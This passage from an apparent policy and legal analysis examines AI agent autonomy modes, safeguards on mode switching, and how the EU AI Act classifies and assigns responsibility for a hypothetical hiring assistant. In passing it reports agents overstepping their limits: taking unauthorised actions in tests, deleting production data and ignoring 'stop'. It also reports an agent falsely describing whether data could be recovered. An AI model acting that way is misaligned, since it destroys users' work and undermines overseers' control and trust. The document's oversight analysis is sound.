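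A rule triggered by a change of mode would have missed all four incidents. A product rule that took effect at release would have missed them too, because they happened in tests of models without the safeguards that customers' versions have. A task rule looks much better here, because anyone who considers breaking into computers dangerous, even in an exercise, has a reason to confirm beforehand that the machines are cut off from the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet first could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It has since increased its monitoring and set requirements for partners who test unreleased models without these safeguards.

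Isolating the machines would not prevent every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. The choice of mode could also have helped, even though no mode changed. Anthropic found that the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents the company studied in depth.

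### Safeguards on the switch

An agent shouldn't be able to approve its own move to a more autonomous mode. Cursor's agent could call a mode-switching tool itself, and the only barrier was a rejection that the software failed to honour. Claude Code lets administrators set a default mode for a whole organisation or disable auto mode. The company with the workplace assistant could let any employee switch to a less autonomous mode, but let only the head of recruitment turn on unattended mode for rejecting candidates.

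Strict authorisation can encourage riskier workarounds. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. If employees had to wait two days for permission to use a moderately autonomous mode, some would probably use a riskier one without permission.

Notifying users of a change in mode takes less effort. Anthropic announced its new default a week ahead and said it would email the administrators of large corporate accounts before changing theirs. That is reasonable for a planned change, but a fault can change the mode without warning, so the product also needs to show the change when it happens and preferably pause until the user responds. These notices don't reach people outside the company using the product, such as job applicants, who cannot know that a recruiter has stopped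 reading the applications.

Logging matters most after something goes wrong. When the user reported destructive commands in Plan mode, Cursor asked for a screenshot and confirmation that the Plan mode indicator had been on. An outside investigator would have even less information. A useful log would record the old and new modes, the time, and the person or program that made the switch. It should also record the permissions in force, which mattered more than the mode at both Replit and PocketOS. An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for a log. The Replit agent's statement about recovery was false, and the "confession" that Crane quotes is text the model generated afterwards, when he asked why it had deleted the data.

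Expiry limits how long a mistaken authorisation can last. SaaStr recommends that agents get access to live data only with "explicit, temporary authorization". Railway's newer connection for AI tools, as Abdelwahab describes it, issues short-lived tokens that cover only the projects a user selects, whereas the token in the PocketOS case was long-lived and covered the whole account. A mode could expire in the same way. If an employee turned on unattended mode on Friday night to tidy files, it would lapse on Saturday morning, and Monday's rejections would start in approve mode. This is harder with scheduled work, because someone would have to keep renewing the permission and might start doing so automatically, as people do when they click through prompts.

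The last safeguard is a reliable way to return to the less autonomous mode. Claude Code returns to manual approval if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This suits an agent that keeps running into trouble, but the deletion at PocketOS took only one command. Returning to manual approval also hands control to someone who may not have been following the work, a problem carmakers know from automated driving. If Yue's report is accurate, typing "stop" to the agent isn't enough, so the control has to work from outside the agent, for instance by cutting off its access to the inbox.

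Switching back to a less autonomous mode doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Railway's 48-hour delay solves this for deleted data. For rejection emails, the company could have the assistant wait a day before sending each one, which would give a recruiter time to notice that the assistant had been running unattended.

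## Does the EU AI Act classify products, modes or tasks?

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system mainly by the tasks its provider intends it to perform. The workplace assistant could therefore be high-risk because it ranks job applicants, even if a person approves every step. Its class stays the same if a recruiter switches it from approve mode to unattended mode. The mode matters later, when the provider of a high-risk system has to work out how people will oversee it.

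### The AI system and its intended purpose

Under Article 3(1), the outputs of an AI system include "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". This covers both advice and action, so the assistant is an AI system whether it suggests a ranking of applicants in chat or sends emails overnight. The Act does not set a level of autonomy at which a system becomes high-risk.

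The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that an agent typically counts as an AI system because it contains a general-purpose AI model and some form of interface. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary, so more specific rules may follow.

The next step is to establish the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence is the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. In its guidance on classification, the Commission rejects the reading that "conditions of use" includes the mode. Under that reading, a product sold only for use with human approval would have a different purpose from one that runs alone.

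That guidance is still a draft. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline mentioned in Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) argues that enforcement authorities will start from the guidelines, and that a company that departs from them will need to document sound reasons for doing so.

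According to Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, lists a newer Commission draft on a different subject but no final classification guidelines. The May text is therefore probably still the latest, and the details below could change.

Paragraph 12 of the draft has the largest consequences for products like the assistant. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider that tried to avoid high-risk status by advertising a helper for all kinds of office work, without mentioning hiring, would therefore probably bring hiring within the intended purpose. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough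 if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

A provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk class would have to rule out use in hiring, clearly and specifically, in all its materials. A promotional video showing a recruiter using the assistant would contradict that exclusion.

This reading stretches the word "intended". The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that a provider can predict but doesn't intend, and these fall outside the intended purpose by definition. Yet under paragraph 12, a foreseeable use counts as intended unless the provider has properly ruled it out. This is sensible for a company that profits from its product's wide range of uses, but a court might find that it goes beyond the text of Article 3(12).

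One listed use is enough to make a system high-risk, even if it has many other purposes. The provider assesses the system itself before it reaches the market, and the authorities supervise that assessment. Classification therefore depends on the tasks the provider intends, which may differ from those people later set. If the assistant's provider had properly excluded hiring but a recruiter used the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the provider's classification would still be correct, though Article 25 can make the employer responsible as a provider.

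### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act provides two routes to high-risk status. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product. It applies only if the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. This route depends on the product, and it doesn't include the workplace assistant because no listed safety law covers office software of this kind.

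Article 6(2) classifies AI systems by use. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Under this article, a system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. In employment, the list covers recruiting and selecting people, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also covers decisions about existing workers, such as promoting or dismissing them.

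Two of the European Commission's examples show that purpose matters more than technique. Software that compares CVs with a job description and ranks the candidates for a recruiter is high-risk, but software that makes much the same comparison for a candidate and suggests changes to the CV is not. The candidate's tool may affect who gets the job, but the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its recommendations.

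The Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the EU Council's final approval of the amendment in June 2026.

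One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would give providers a recognised way to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that the first standard, on quality management, appeared only that month. The rules for Annex I products may also become lighter. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) says that the Commission must now specify which obligations it may limit for those systems, and under what conditions.

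### The filter for minor tasks

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid high-risk status through Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the "filter". The filter exempts systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision, and a system must meet at least one of four conditions to qualify. It isn't available for Annex I products. The examples below come mostly from the European Commission's draft.

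| Condition | What can qualify | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| It improves the result of a finished human activity | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Producing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in how a teacher has graded | Proposing a new assessment based on the old ones |
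| It prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

A system needs to meet only one condition to pass the filter, with no further test of how dangerous it is. The draft guidelines compensate by interpreting each condition narrowly. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the filter could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

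A single feature can determine whether a tool performs a procedural task or an evaluation. In one of the Commission's examples, the filter covers a tool that writes job descriptions from duties and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen. The tool becomes high-risk if it chooses the necessary qualifications itself, or if it also evaluates CVs against the description and recommends candidates.

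A system that profiles people can't use the filter. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them. The rule protects everyone whose data the system evaluates, including its users. The draft describes a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions. Such a tool would normally qualify for the filter, but this one is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

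Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the filter. Under the draft, a provider has to record which condition the system meets and why it does not profile people, and then register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask for the record, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

A provider might also try to avoid high-risk classification by splitting a product into parts. It could sell one component that extracts facts from CVs, another that compares them with the job and a third that sorts the results, and argue that each does something minor. The Commission would assess the parts as one system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It would do the same for agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Procedural parts can keep their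 exemption only if they are genuinely separable and don't feed material into the assessment of an individual case.

The draft is less clear about minor tasks inside agents. Paragraph 75 treats an agent's linked actions as one system only if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90, read literally, removes the filter for any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". A harmless administrative tool could then become high-risk simply because an agent runs it. Paragraph 90 refers back to the earlier discussion of linked systems, so the Commission probably meant to include the same limit. If the final guidelines keep the wording, providers of agents will have reason to worry about even their most routine features.

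### Ranking, rejecting and scheduling

The next table applies these rules to the workplace assistant. Each row assumes that the provider sells a separate system that does only that job, in that mode.

| Job | Mode | Does Annex III list the use? | Does the filter apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an order of applicants | Chat (L1) | Yes | No | High-risk |
| Rank applicants | Approve (L4) | Yes | No | High-risk |
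| Choose applicants to reject and email them | Unattended (L5) | Yes | No | High-risk |
| Schedule interviews | Unattended (L5) | Yes | Yes, as a narrow procedural task | Not high-risk |
| Tidy files | Unattended (L5) | No | Not needed | Not high-risk |

*Ranking with approval* is high-risk even though the recruiter can refuse to enter the ranking in the hiring system. The draft includes a very similar tool, whose users can review, override or add to its recommendations, and classifies it as high-risk because its scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision. Under the Act, it is enough for the AI to appreciably influence the choice, for instance by moving some applicants up the list; it doesn't have to determine who gets the job.

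None of the filter's conditions would help the provider. Ranking applicants is too evaluative to be a procedural or preparatory task. It also happens before the recruiter has completed any assessment that the AI could improve or compare with earlier ones. The assistant would almost certainly be profiling the applicants too, since it uses their personal data to judge how well they would do the job. The same reasoning applies to chat mode.

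*Rejecting applicants unattended* is high-risk for the same reasons, and the lack of a human reviewer does not change its classification. The nearest example in the draft is a system that tests the eyesight and reaction speed of would-be pilots, whose results directly determine which roles they are eligible for. The Commission puts it in the same class as the ranking tool that recruiters can override.

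The Act's treatment of rejections is less clear if the assistant only sends the emails. Suppose the recruiter reads all 200 applications, decides whom to reject and gives the assistant the final list. The Commission exempts a system that sends personalised emails acknowledging applications, because these don't affect anyone's chances. Rejection emails sent from a recruiter's own list don't affect them either, so a separate mailing tool could plausibly qualify for the filter. It would lose that exemption if it worked together with the assistant's ranking, because the two would then form one system that decides whom to reject.

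*Scheduling interviews* is exempt if the system does nothing else. The Commission describes a system that finds times that suit both sides, sends reminders and arranges accommodations such as a sign language interpreter. It doesn't say that a person must approve each appointment, so the system could apparently run unattended and remain exempt. A system that gave the earliest appointments to the candidates it ranked highest, or offered none to those it ranked lowest, would no longer be purely logistical.

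These classifications depend little on autonomy. Scheduling at L5 is exempt, while suggesting a ranking at L1 is high-risk. A regulator who inspected only the most autonomous modes would miss the ranking task.

These results also depend on how the provider packages the assistant. If it sells one product for all five jobs, the intended purpose includes hiring, so the whole system is high-risk except for any separable function. A filing feature built into the same assistant would probably not count as separable, because the draft's test includes whether the provider puts the function into service independently. The assistant would remain high-risk even on nights when it only tidied files. In this respect, the Act uses the listed task to decide whether a system is high-risk, but applies that status to the system rather than to the task.

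### Where the mode comes back

Under paragraph 70 of the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, since adding a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. This position also prevents providers from avoiding Article 14, which requires human oversight of every high-risk system. If having a human overseer were enough to remove high-risk status, a provider could escape that duty by promising oversight, and nobody would have to check whether the overseer was effective.

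Human involvement can matter to the filter, but only as evidence of the system's task. Suppose a recruiter writes an assessment of each applicant and the assistant then checks the text for contradictions. The recruiter's finished assessment helps to show that the assistant is only improving human work. If the assistant ranks the applicants first and the recruiter then approves the ranking, the AI has done the evaluation. The Commission explicitly rules out exempting a system just because the provider has added a requirement for human involvement.

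The condition about patterns in past decisions comes closest to a rule about modes. It requires "proper human review" before the system's findings can influence or replace an earlier human assessment. Under the draft, this review must be meaningful and comprehensive and consider the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the AI's result, so an approval button alone wouldn't be enough.

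For high-risk systems, Article 14 takes the mode into account directly. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with oversight measures that suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider can build the oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

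For ranking in approve mode, effective oversight might mean showing the recruiter the original application beside the score and making it as easy to change the order as to accept it. The provider would also have to account for recruiters who stop reading after many prompts. It could limit the number of approvals in one sitting, or insert a few deliberately bad rankings to check whether the recruiter notices them.

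Unattended rejection needs different measures, because no recruiter is present to disagree and switching the system off doesn't undo rejections already sent. The provider might hold each batch for a day, have a recruiter check a sample, or keep borderline cases out of unattended mode. If it found no measure that worked, it would have to remove the mode for this task. Article 14 could therefore restrict an autonomous mode in practice, even though the mode isn't what made the system high-risk.

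Under Article 14, two people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output in advance, and it has no equivalent rule for hiring, so the Act doesn't automatically forbid unattended rejections. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is stricter. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. An employer that complies with the AI Act's classification rules could therefore still change its legal position by choosing unattended mode over approve mode.

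### The case for leaving mode out of classification

The main advantage of the Commission's approach is that providers can't avoid regulation by adding a nominal reviewer. If the Act exempted any hiring system whose output a person approves, the assistant's provider could disable unattended mode, add an "approve all" button and sell the product as low-risk. Applicants would be no better off if the recruiter clicked the button without reading the output.

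This kind of inattention is common enough that designers should account for it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment usually approved even a clearly dangerous command, and a doubtful ranking is much harder to spot. The European Commission's own hiring example is a background-check tool that labels applicants "high risk". Human review is formally part of the process, but the employer may move those applicants down the list or exclude them before a caseworker opens the file.

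A classification based on intended tasks is also fairly stable. The provider has to classify the system before release, when it can't know which mode a recruiter will choose or which default an administrator will set. If the class depended on the mode, the assistant could become high-risk when the recruiter went home in the evening and stop being high-risk the next morning, long before anyone could finish the testing and documentation.

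### The case against

The approach treats very different risks alike. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, a careful recruiter in approve mode cut wrongful rejections from 10 to 2, but that reduction does not change the assistant's risk class. A provider that removed unattended mode would still have a high-risk system, although it might find Article 14 easier to satisfy.

The Act could in principle put a system in a lower risk class if it had a proven reviewer. The condition on "proper human review" shows that its drafters could distinguish a real check from a nominal one. Before release, the provider can test whether its interface helps people find mistakes, but it can't show that recruiters at a particular company will keep looking for them when 900 applications arrive. An exemption that relied on continued review would therefore be easy to claim but hard to verify. It seems better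 to let good oversight reduce the burden of compliance than to let it remove the duty to comply.

The more serious gap is in tasks that Annex III doesn't list. An assistant that permanently deletes a company's files overnight isn't high-risk for that reason, even if no one supervises it. The list also omits the coding jobs that ended in deleted databases at SaaStr and PocketOS, so Article 14 wouldn't have required human oversight in either case. The Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models address some of the dangers of autonomous agents, but its high-risk rules focus on decisions about people and the safety of regulated products and infrastructure.

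The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add new uses to it. When adding one, it must consider under Article 7 how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it, so autonomy can influence which tasks go on the list. But each new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and "working unattended with permission to delete things" describes a mode and a set of permissions that could occur in any of them.

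## Who is responsible when the mode or purpose changes after release?

A provider classifies and assesses a high-risk system before selling it, but the system or its use can change afterwards. A recruiter may switch modes, an administrator may remove a prompt, or a department may find a new use for an existing assistant. Under the EU AI Act, some of these changes require a new assessment, and some make the customer the provider.

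### How a deployer becomes a provider

An employer that uses a high-risk hiring assistant starts out as a deployer, with duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

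A provider's duties are much heavier, and few personnel departments could meet them. These duties include a risk management process that lasts as long as the system does, detailed technical documentation, a quality management system and the conformity assessment.

Article 25(1) lists three ways in which a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on these duties. It can put its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. It can make a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. Or it can change the intended purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk", including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. A change of mode isn't on the list, so it shifts responsibility only if it amounts to a substantial modification or changes the purpose.

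Under Article 25(2), the first provider then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" and has to help its successor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that also postponed the high-risk rules, specifies that this help includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, for example for testing. The first provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

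Despite that exemption, a first provider who forbade high-risk changes might still owe assistance as a supplier, as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it needs, and it contains no matching exemption.

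The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but it doesn't appear to have published them as of early December 2026. Until then, companies have to rely on the Act's wording and on commentators.

### When a changed system is still the same system

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose that the provider assessed. The modified system is legally a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. But Schnurr notes that under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

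The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so removing an approval step can affect compliance even if the model stays the same. According to *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing office agents, one model carries different risks under different permissions and tools, which is a technical reason to take such changes seriously. Schnurr suggests that official guidance list changes to oversight arrangements among those that may count, alongside changes to the model, its tools and its safeguards. The Act itself has no such list.

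Responsibility depends largely on how broad the initial assessment was. If a provider assesses the assistant's chat, approve and unattended modes together, its customers are free to switch among them. Assessing only approve mode saves money at first, but leaves any later unattended mode outside the assessment. "Foreseen" is better read as meaning that the provider assessed the change and found the result compliant, not merely that it predicted the change. Otherwise, a provider could write in its risk file that administrators might switch off approvals, and nobody who switched them off would ever have made a substantial modification.

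Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, connects these rules with the old philosophical question of how many parts of a ship someone can replace before it becomes a different ship. On his account, an AI system remains the same over time if its function, "trustworthiness profile" and "trustworthiness level" do. The profile is the set of documented commitments about how the system will work, such as how accurate, fair and explainable it will be. The level is a measure of how well the system meets those commitments.

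Ferrario's example is a hospital program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it on new data for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario sides with the clinicians unless the provider had planned the changes in advance, because the new constraints and explanations alter the commitments.

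The same test works fairly well for the workplace assistant, where the result depends on which safeguards the provider promised for each mode. Suppose the provider promised in its documents that a recruiter would review every rejection. An unattended mode breaks that promise, so the assistant becomes a different system even though it still ranks and rejects applicants. If the provider had instead promised a day's delay and a sample check whenever the assistant runs unattended, it would remain the same system after switching modes.

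Ferrario's third element fits the Act less well. He proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into a single level with a few broad bands, so that small fluctuations don't trigger a new assessment but a fall into a lower band does. This would spare providers much unnecessary paperwork. But a strong result on one quality could offset a weak result on another, and the Act's requirements apply separately. An update that made the assistant more accurate but removed the approval step might leave the combined level unchanged, even though the assistant would no longer meet Article 14's requirement for human oversight.

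Ferrario also considers when two copies running at the same time count as one system, and finds that the Act has no test for this. Suppose an authority discovers that the assistant wrongly rejects applicants at an employer that uses unattended mode. A second employer uses only approve mode. If the two copies are one system, any correction should reach both employers. If they are separate systems, the second employer's applicants may have to wait for their own investigation.

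It is not always obvious who is responsible for a change. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one program's risk scores set the alarm thresholds of another. An update that improves the first program can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has altered the second. Agents can also change through use, as they accumulate memory and respond to feedback. Article 43(4) permits such learning if the provider determined and documented its limits in advance. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents under EU Law*, conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, a provider that cannot tell whether its assistant has started consulting recruiters less often has a compliance problem, whether or not the drift counts as a substantial modification.

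### Four changes to the workplace assistant

In the first three cases below, the provider sells the assistant for hiring, so it is high-risk from the start. In the fourth, the provider sells it as a general office assistant.

| Change | Has the purpose changed? | Is it a substantial modification? | Who is the provider afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter selects a documented unattended mode | No | No, if the initial assessment covered the mode | The original provider |
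| An administrator removes approval steps against the instructions | Probably not | Probably | Probably the employer |
| An update adds an unattended mode | No | Yes, unless the provider had already planned and assessed it | The original provider |
| A customer uses a general assistant to rank applicants | Yes, if the provider had properly excluded hiring | Not needed, because a changed purpose is enough | The customer if the provider had excluded hiring, otherwise probably the original provider |

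When a recruiter selects an unattended mode that the provider documented and assessed, the provider and the employer keep their existing roles. The provider must have designed the mode so that people can oversee it effectively, and the employer must use it as instructed. If the instructions require someone to check a sample of rejections each morning and nobody does, the employer has breached Article 26 but has not modified the assistant.

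The answer is less certain if the manual describes the mode but the assessment never covered it. Schnurr describes a similar case in which a personnel department uses the vendor's settings screen to change how a hiring system weighs candidates and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The risks may change even though the code and training data don't, and he leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. Treating the employer as the provider because it used a control that came with the product would be harsh. A more natural conclusion is that the original provider sold a mode it hadn't properly assessed.

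Next, suppose an administrator disables the approval prompts, although the instructions forbid it. The assistant still ranks and rejects applicants, so its purpose is probably the same, but the change affects its compliance with the human oversight requirement, and the provider never approved this configuration. Under the wording of Article 3(23), this looks like a substantial modification, which would make the employer the provider. The employer would then have to complete a full conformity assessment because of a change to one setting.

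A reasonable argument against this result is that Article 26 already requires deployers to follow the instructions, and that duty would mean little if every serious breach turned them into providers. A workable test could distinguish neglecting a safeguard from removing it. If a recruiter approves 200 rejections without reading them, the recruiter has neglected the safeguard, and the employer is responsible for that as a deployer. An administrator who removes the approval step has changed what the assistant can do. No court or regulator has settled the point, and the Act doesn't specify whether an employer stops being the provider if it restores the approval step the next day.

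The original provider is exempt from helping a successor only if it specified that the system must not be changed *into* a high-risk one. This assistant was already high-risk when it was sold, so Article 25(2), read literally, obliges the provider to hand documentation to a customer that ignored its instructions. The provider may never learn of the change because, as Schnurr observes, the Act doesn't appear to require anyone who modifies a system to notify the original provider.

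Responsibility is clearer when the provider itself adds an unattended mode through an update. It remains the provider, and it needs a new assessment before releasing the update unless the earlier one covered the mode. Schnurr gives added tools and greater autonomy as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Shipping the mode switched off probably wouldn't remove the need for a new assessment, because the provider has still changed the system it supplies. The employer has to follow the new instructions and make sure the people overseeing the assistant understand the mode, or keep it disabled.

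Such an update could also end an exemption for older systems. According to the European Commission, the Act applies to high-risk systems sold before a cut-off date only if their designs change significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. One of the Act's recitals treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. An older hiring assistant could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, then come under them when its provider adds an unattended mode.

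A provider might respond by making the change gradually. One update could let recruiters approve rejections in batches of 10, the next could ask them only about borderline cases, and a third could remove the remaining prompts. Each update would look like routine maintenance. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether small updates add up to a substantial modification, but he worries about the cost and wants routine changes to stay outside the rules. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, though CERRE states that its research is independent. The periodic check still seems worth its cost for oversight, because small updates can eventually remove all human review.

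In the last case, a customer starts using a general assistant to rank job applicants. The customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system even without writing new code, because a change of purpose is enough under Article 25(1). In Schnurr's clearest example, a company becomes such a provider by licensing a general chat system and building a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist.

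He finds it much less clear what happens when a company licenses the assistant for all its staff and some recruiters use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Part of the difficulty is that the Act defines intended purpose by the provider's documents, which a recruiter doesn't change by pasting in 20 CVs one afternoon. An employer that tells all its recruiters to rank applicants this way comes closer to giving the assistant a new purpose, but the Act doesn't specify how organised the use has to be. If a single use were enough, thousands of employers could become providers without knowing it.

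### Who is the provider of a general-purpose agent?

In the fourth case, two readings of the Act conflict over whether the provider's duties pass to the party that directs the high-risk use or stay with the company that first supplied the agent. The conflict comes mainly from two texts, Article 25(1) and paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses both.

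Article 25(1) supports the first reading, as it expressly mentions general-purpose systems. The first reading also places responsibility with whoever knows most about the use. An employer knows which jobs it is filling and what happens to the applicants at the bottom of the list. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the company behind a model can't foresee all of this.

The second reading relies on paragraph 12, under which a broadly marketed assistant is high-risk from the start unless its provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses. Unlike an employer with 50 staff, the original provider can change the software, run large tests and spread the cost over many customers. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite American experience of software companies pushing risks onto users who had little practical control over those risks.

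Paragraph 12 partly supports each reading, depending on whether the provider excluded hiring. If the provider never excluded it, the assistant was already high-risk when the employer bought it. Article 25(1)'s rule on changes of purpose covers only systems not classified as high-risk, so it can't make the employer a provider. The employer remains a deployer, as the second reading implies. If the provider clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, an employer that uses the assistant for hiring has changed the assistant's purpose, and the first reading applies.

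The two readings differ less over purpose-built products. A company that sells a recruiting tool under its own name will usually be a provider on either reading, whatever the status of the assistant it is built on. The dispute matters most for employers that use an assistant they have bought.

The phrase "has not been classified as high-risk" in Article 25(1) could undermine this division. If a provider ignored paragraph 12, said nothing about hiring and never classified its assistant, the phrase would literally apply to that assistant. A customer that used it for hiring would then become the provider, and the original provider would lose that role and its duties because it had neglected them. A court would probably read the phrase as meaning systems that are correctly outside the high-risk class, but the Commission should say so in its guidelines on Article 25.

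A correct exclusion of hiring uses keeps the original provider out of the high-risk rules. If the exclusion also amounts to a clear instruction not to make the assistant high-risk, the original provider has no duty to help whoever takes over as provider. The employer would then have to assess the system without the documentation it needs, unless it could obtain those documents under Article 25(4). In practice, the employer would have to stop using the assistant for hiring or buy a product whose provider accepts that use. That may be good for applicants, provided that employers know about the exclusion and respect it.

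Agents make the problem harder because they can take on a high-risk task that nobody gave them. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to clear a backlog and leaves it running unattended. The backlog includes job applications, so the assistant ranks them and sends rejections. The manager didn't decide to use it for hiring, so under the first reading nobody is responsible as provider. Schnurr likewise considers Article 25(1) poorly suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour.

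The second reading works better in this case, but only if the provider hadn't excluded hiring. If it had, the applicants may have no provider to hold responsible under either reading. Schnurr asks whether providers should have to back up such exclusions with technical safeguards. They should when an agent can work unattended. An assistant whose provider excludes hiring should stop and ask the manager what to do when it opens the folder of applications.

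## Would it be better to oversee the model or the company?

The EU AI Act regulates the most powerful models separately from the products built on them, so the company that trained the assistant's model may have duties even when nobody counts as the assistant's provider under the high-risk rules. Three American states instead put duties on the largest developers. Neither approach requires a choice among product, mode and task, because the same model can run in all three of the assistant's modes and one company can be responsible for everything it makes.

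### Duties on the model

The Act's strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Such risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products that use the model. *Article 51*, the classification rule as published online by the European Commission, gives two routes to this status. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

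For the second route, the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII. Most concern size or reach, such as the number of business users. Point (e) covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to. The Commission writes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". But *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, calls for an overall assessment, so autonomy seems more likely to settle a borderline case than to bring a weak model into scope.

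"Autonomy" in point (e) probably means what a model can do alone, since it appears among the results of capability evaluations. On the L1 to L5 scale, by contrast, the workplace assistant's model works at L1 in chat and L5 overnight. A designation based on point (e) would apply to the model in both modes.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. These duties apply even if the provider keeps the model inside its own product, because, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as on the market when its provider builds it into a system it sells. The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since August 2026, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview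 of the Code of Practice* notes that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

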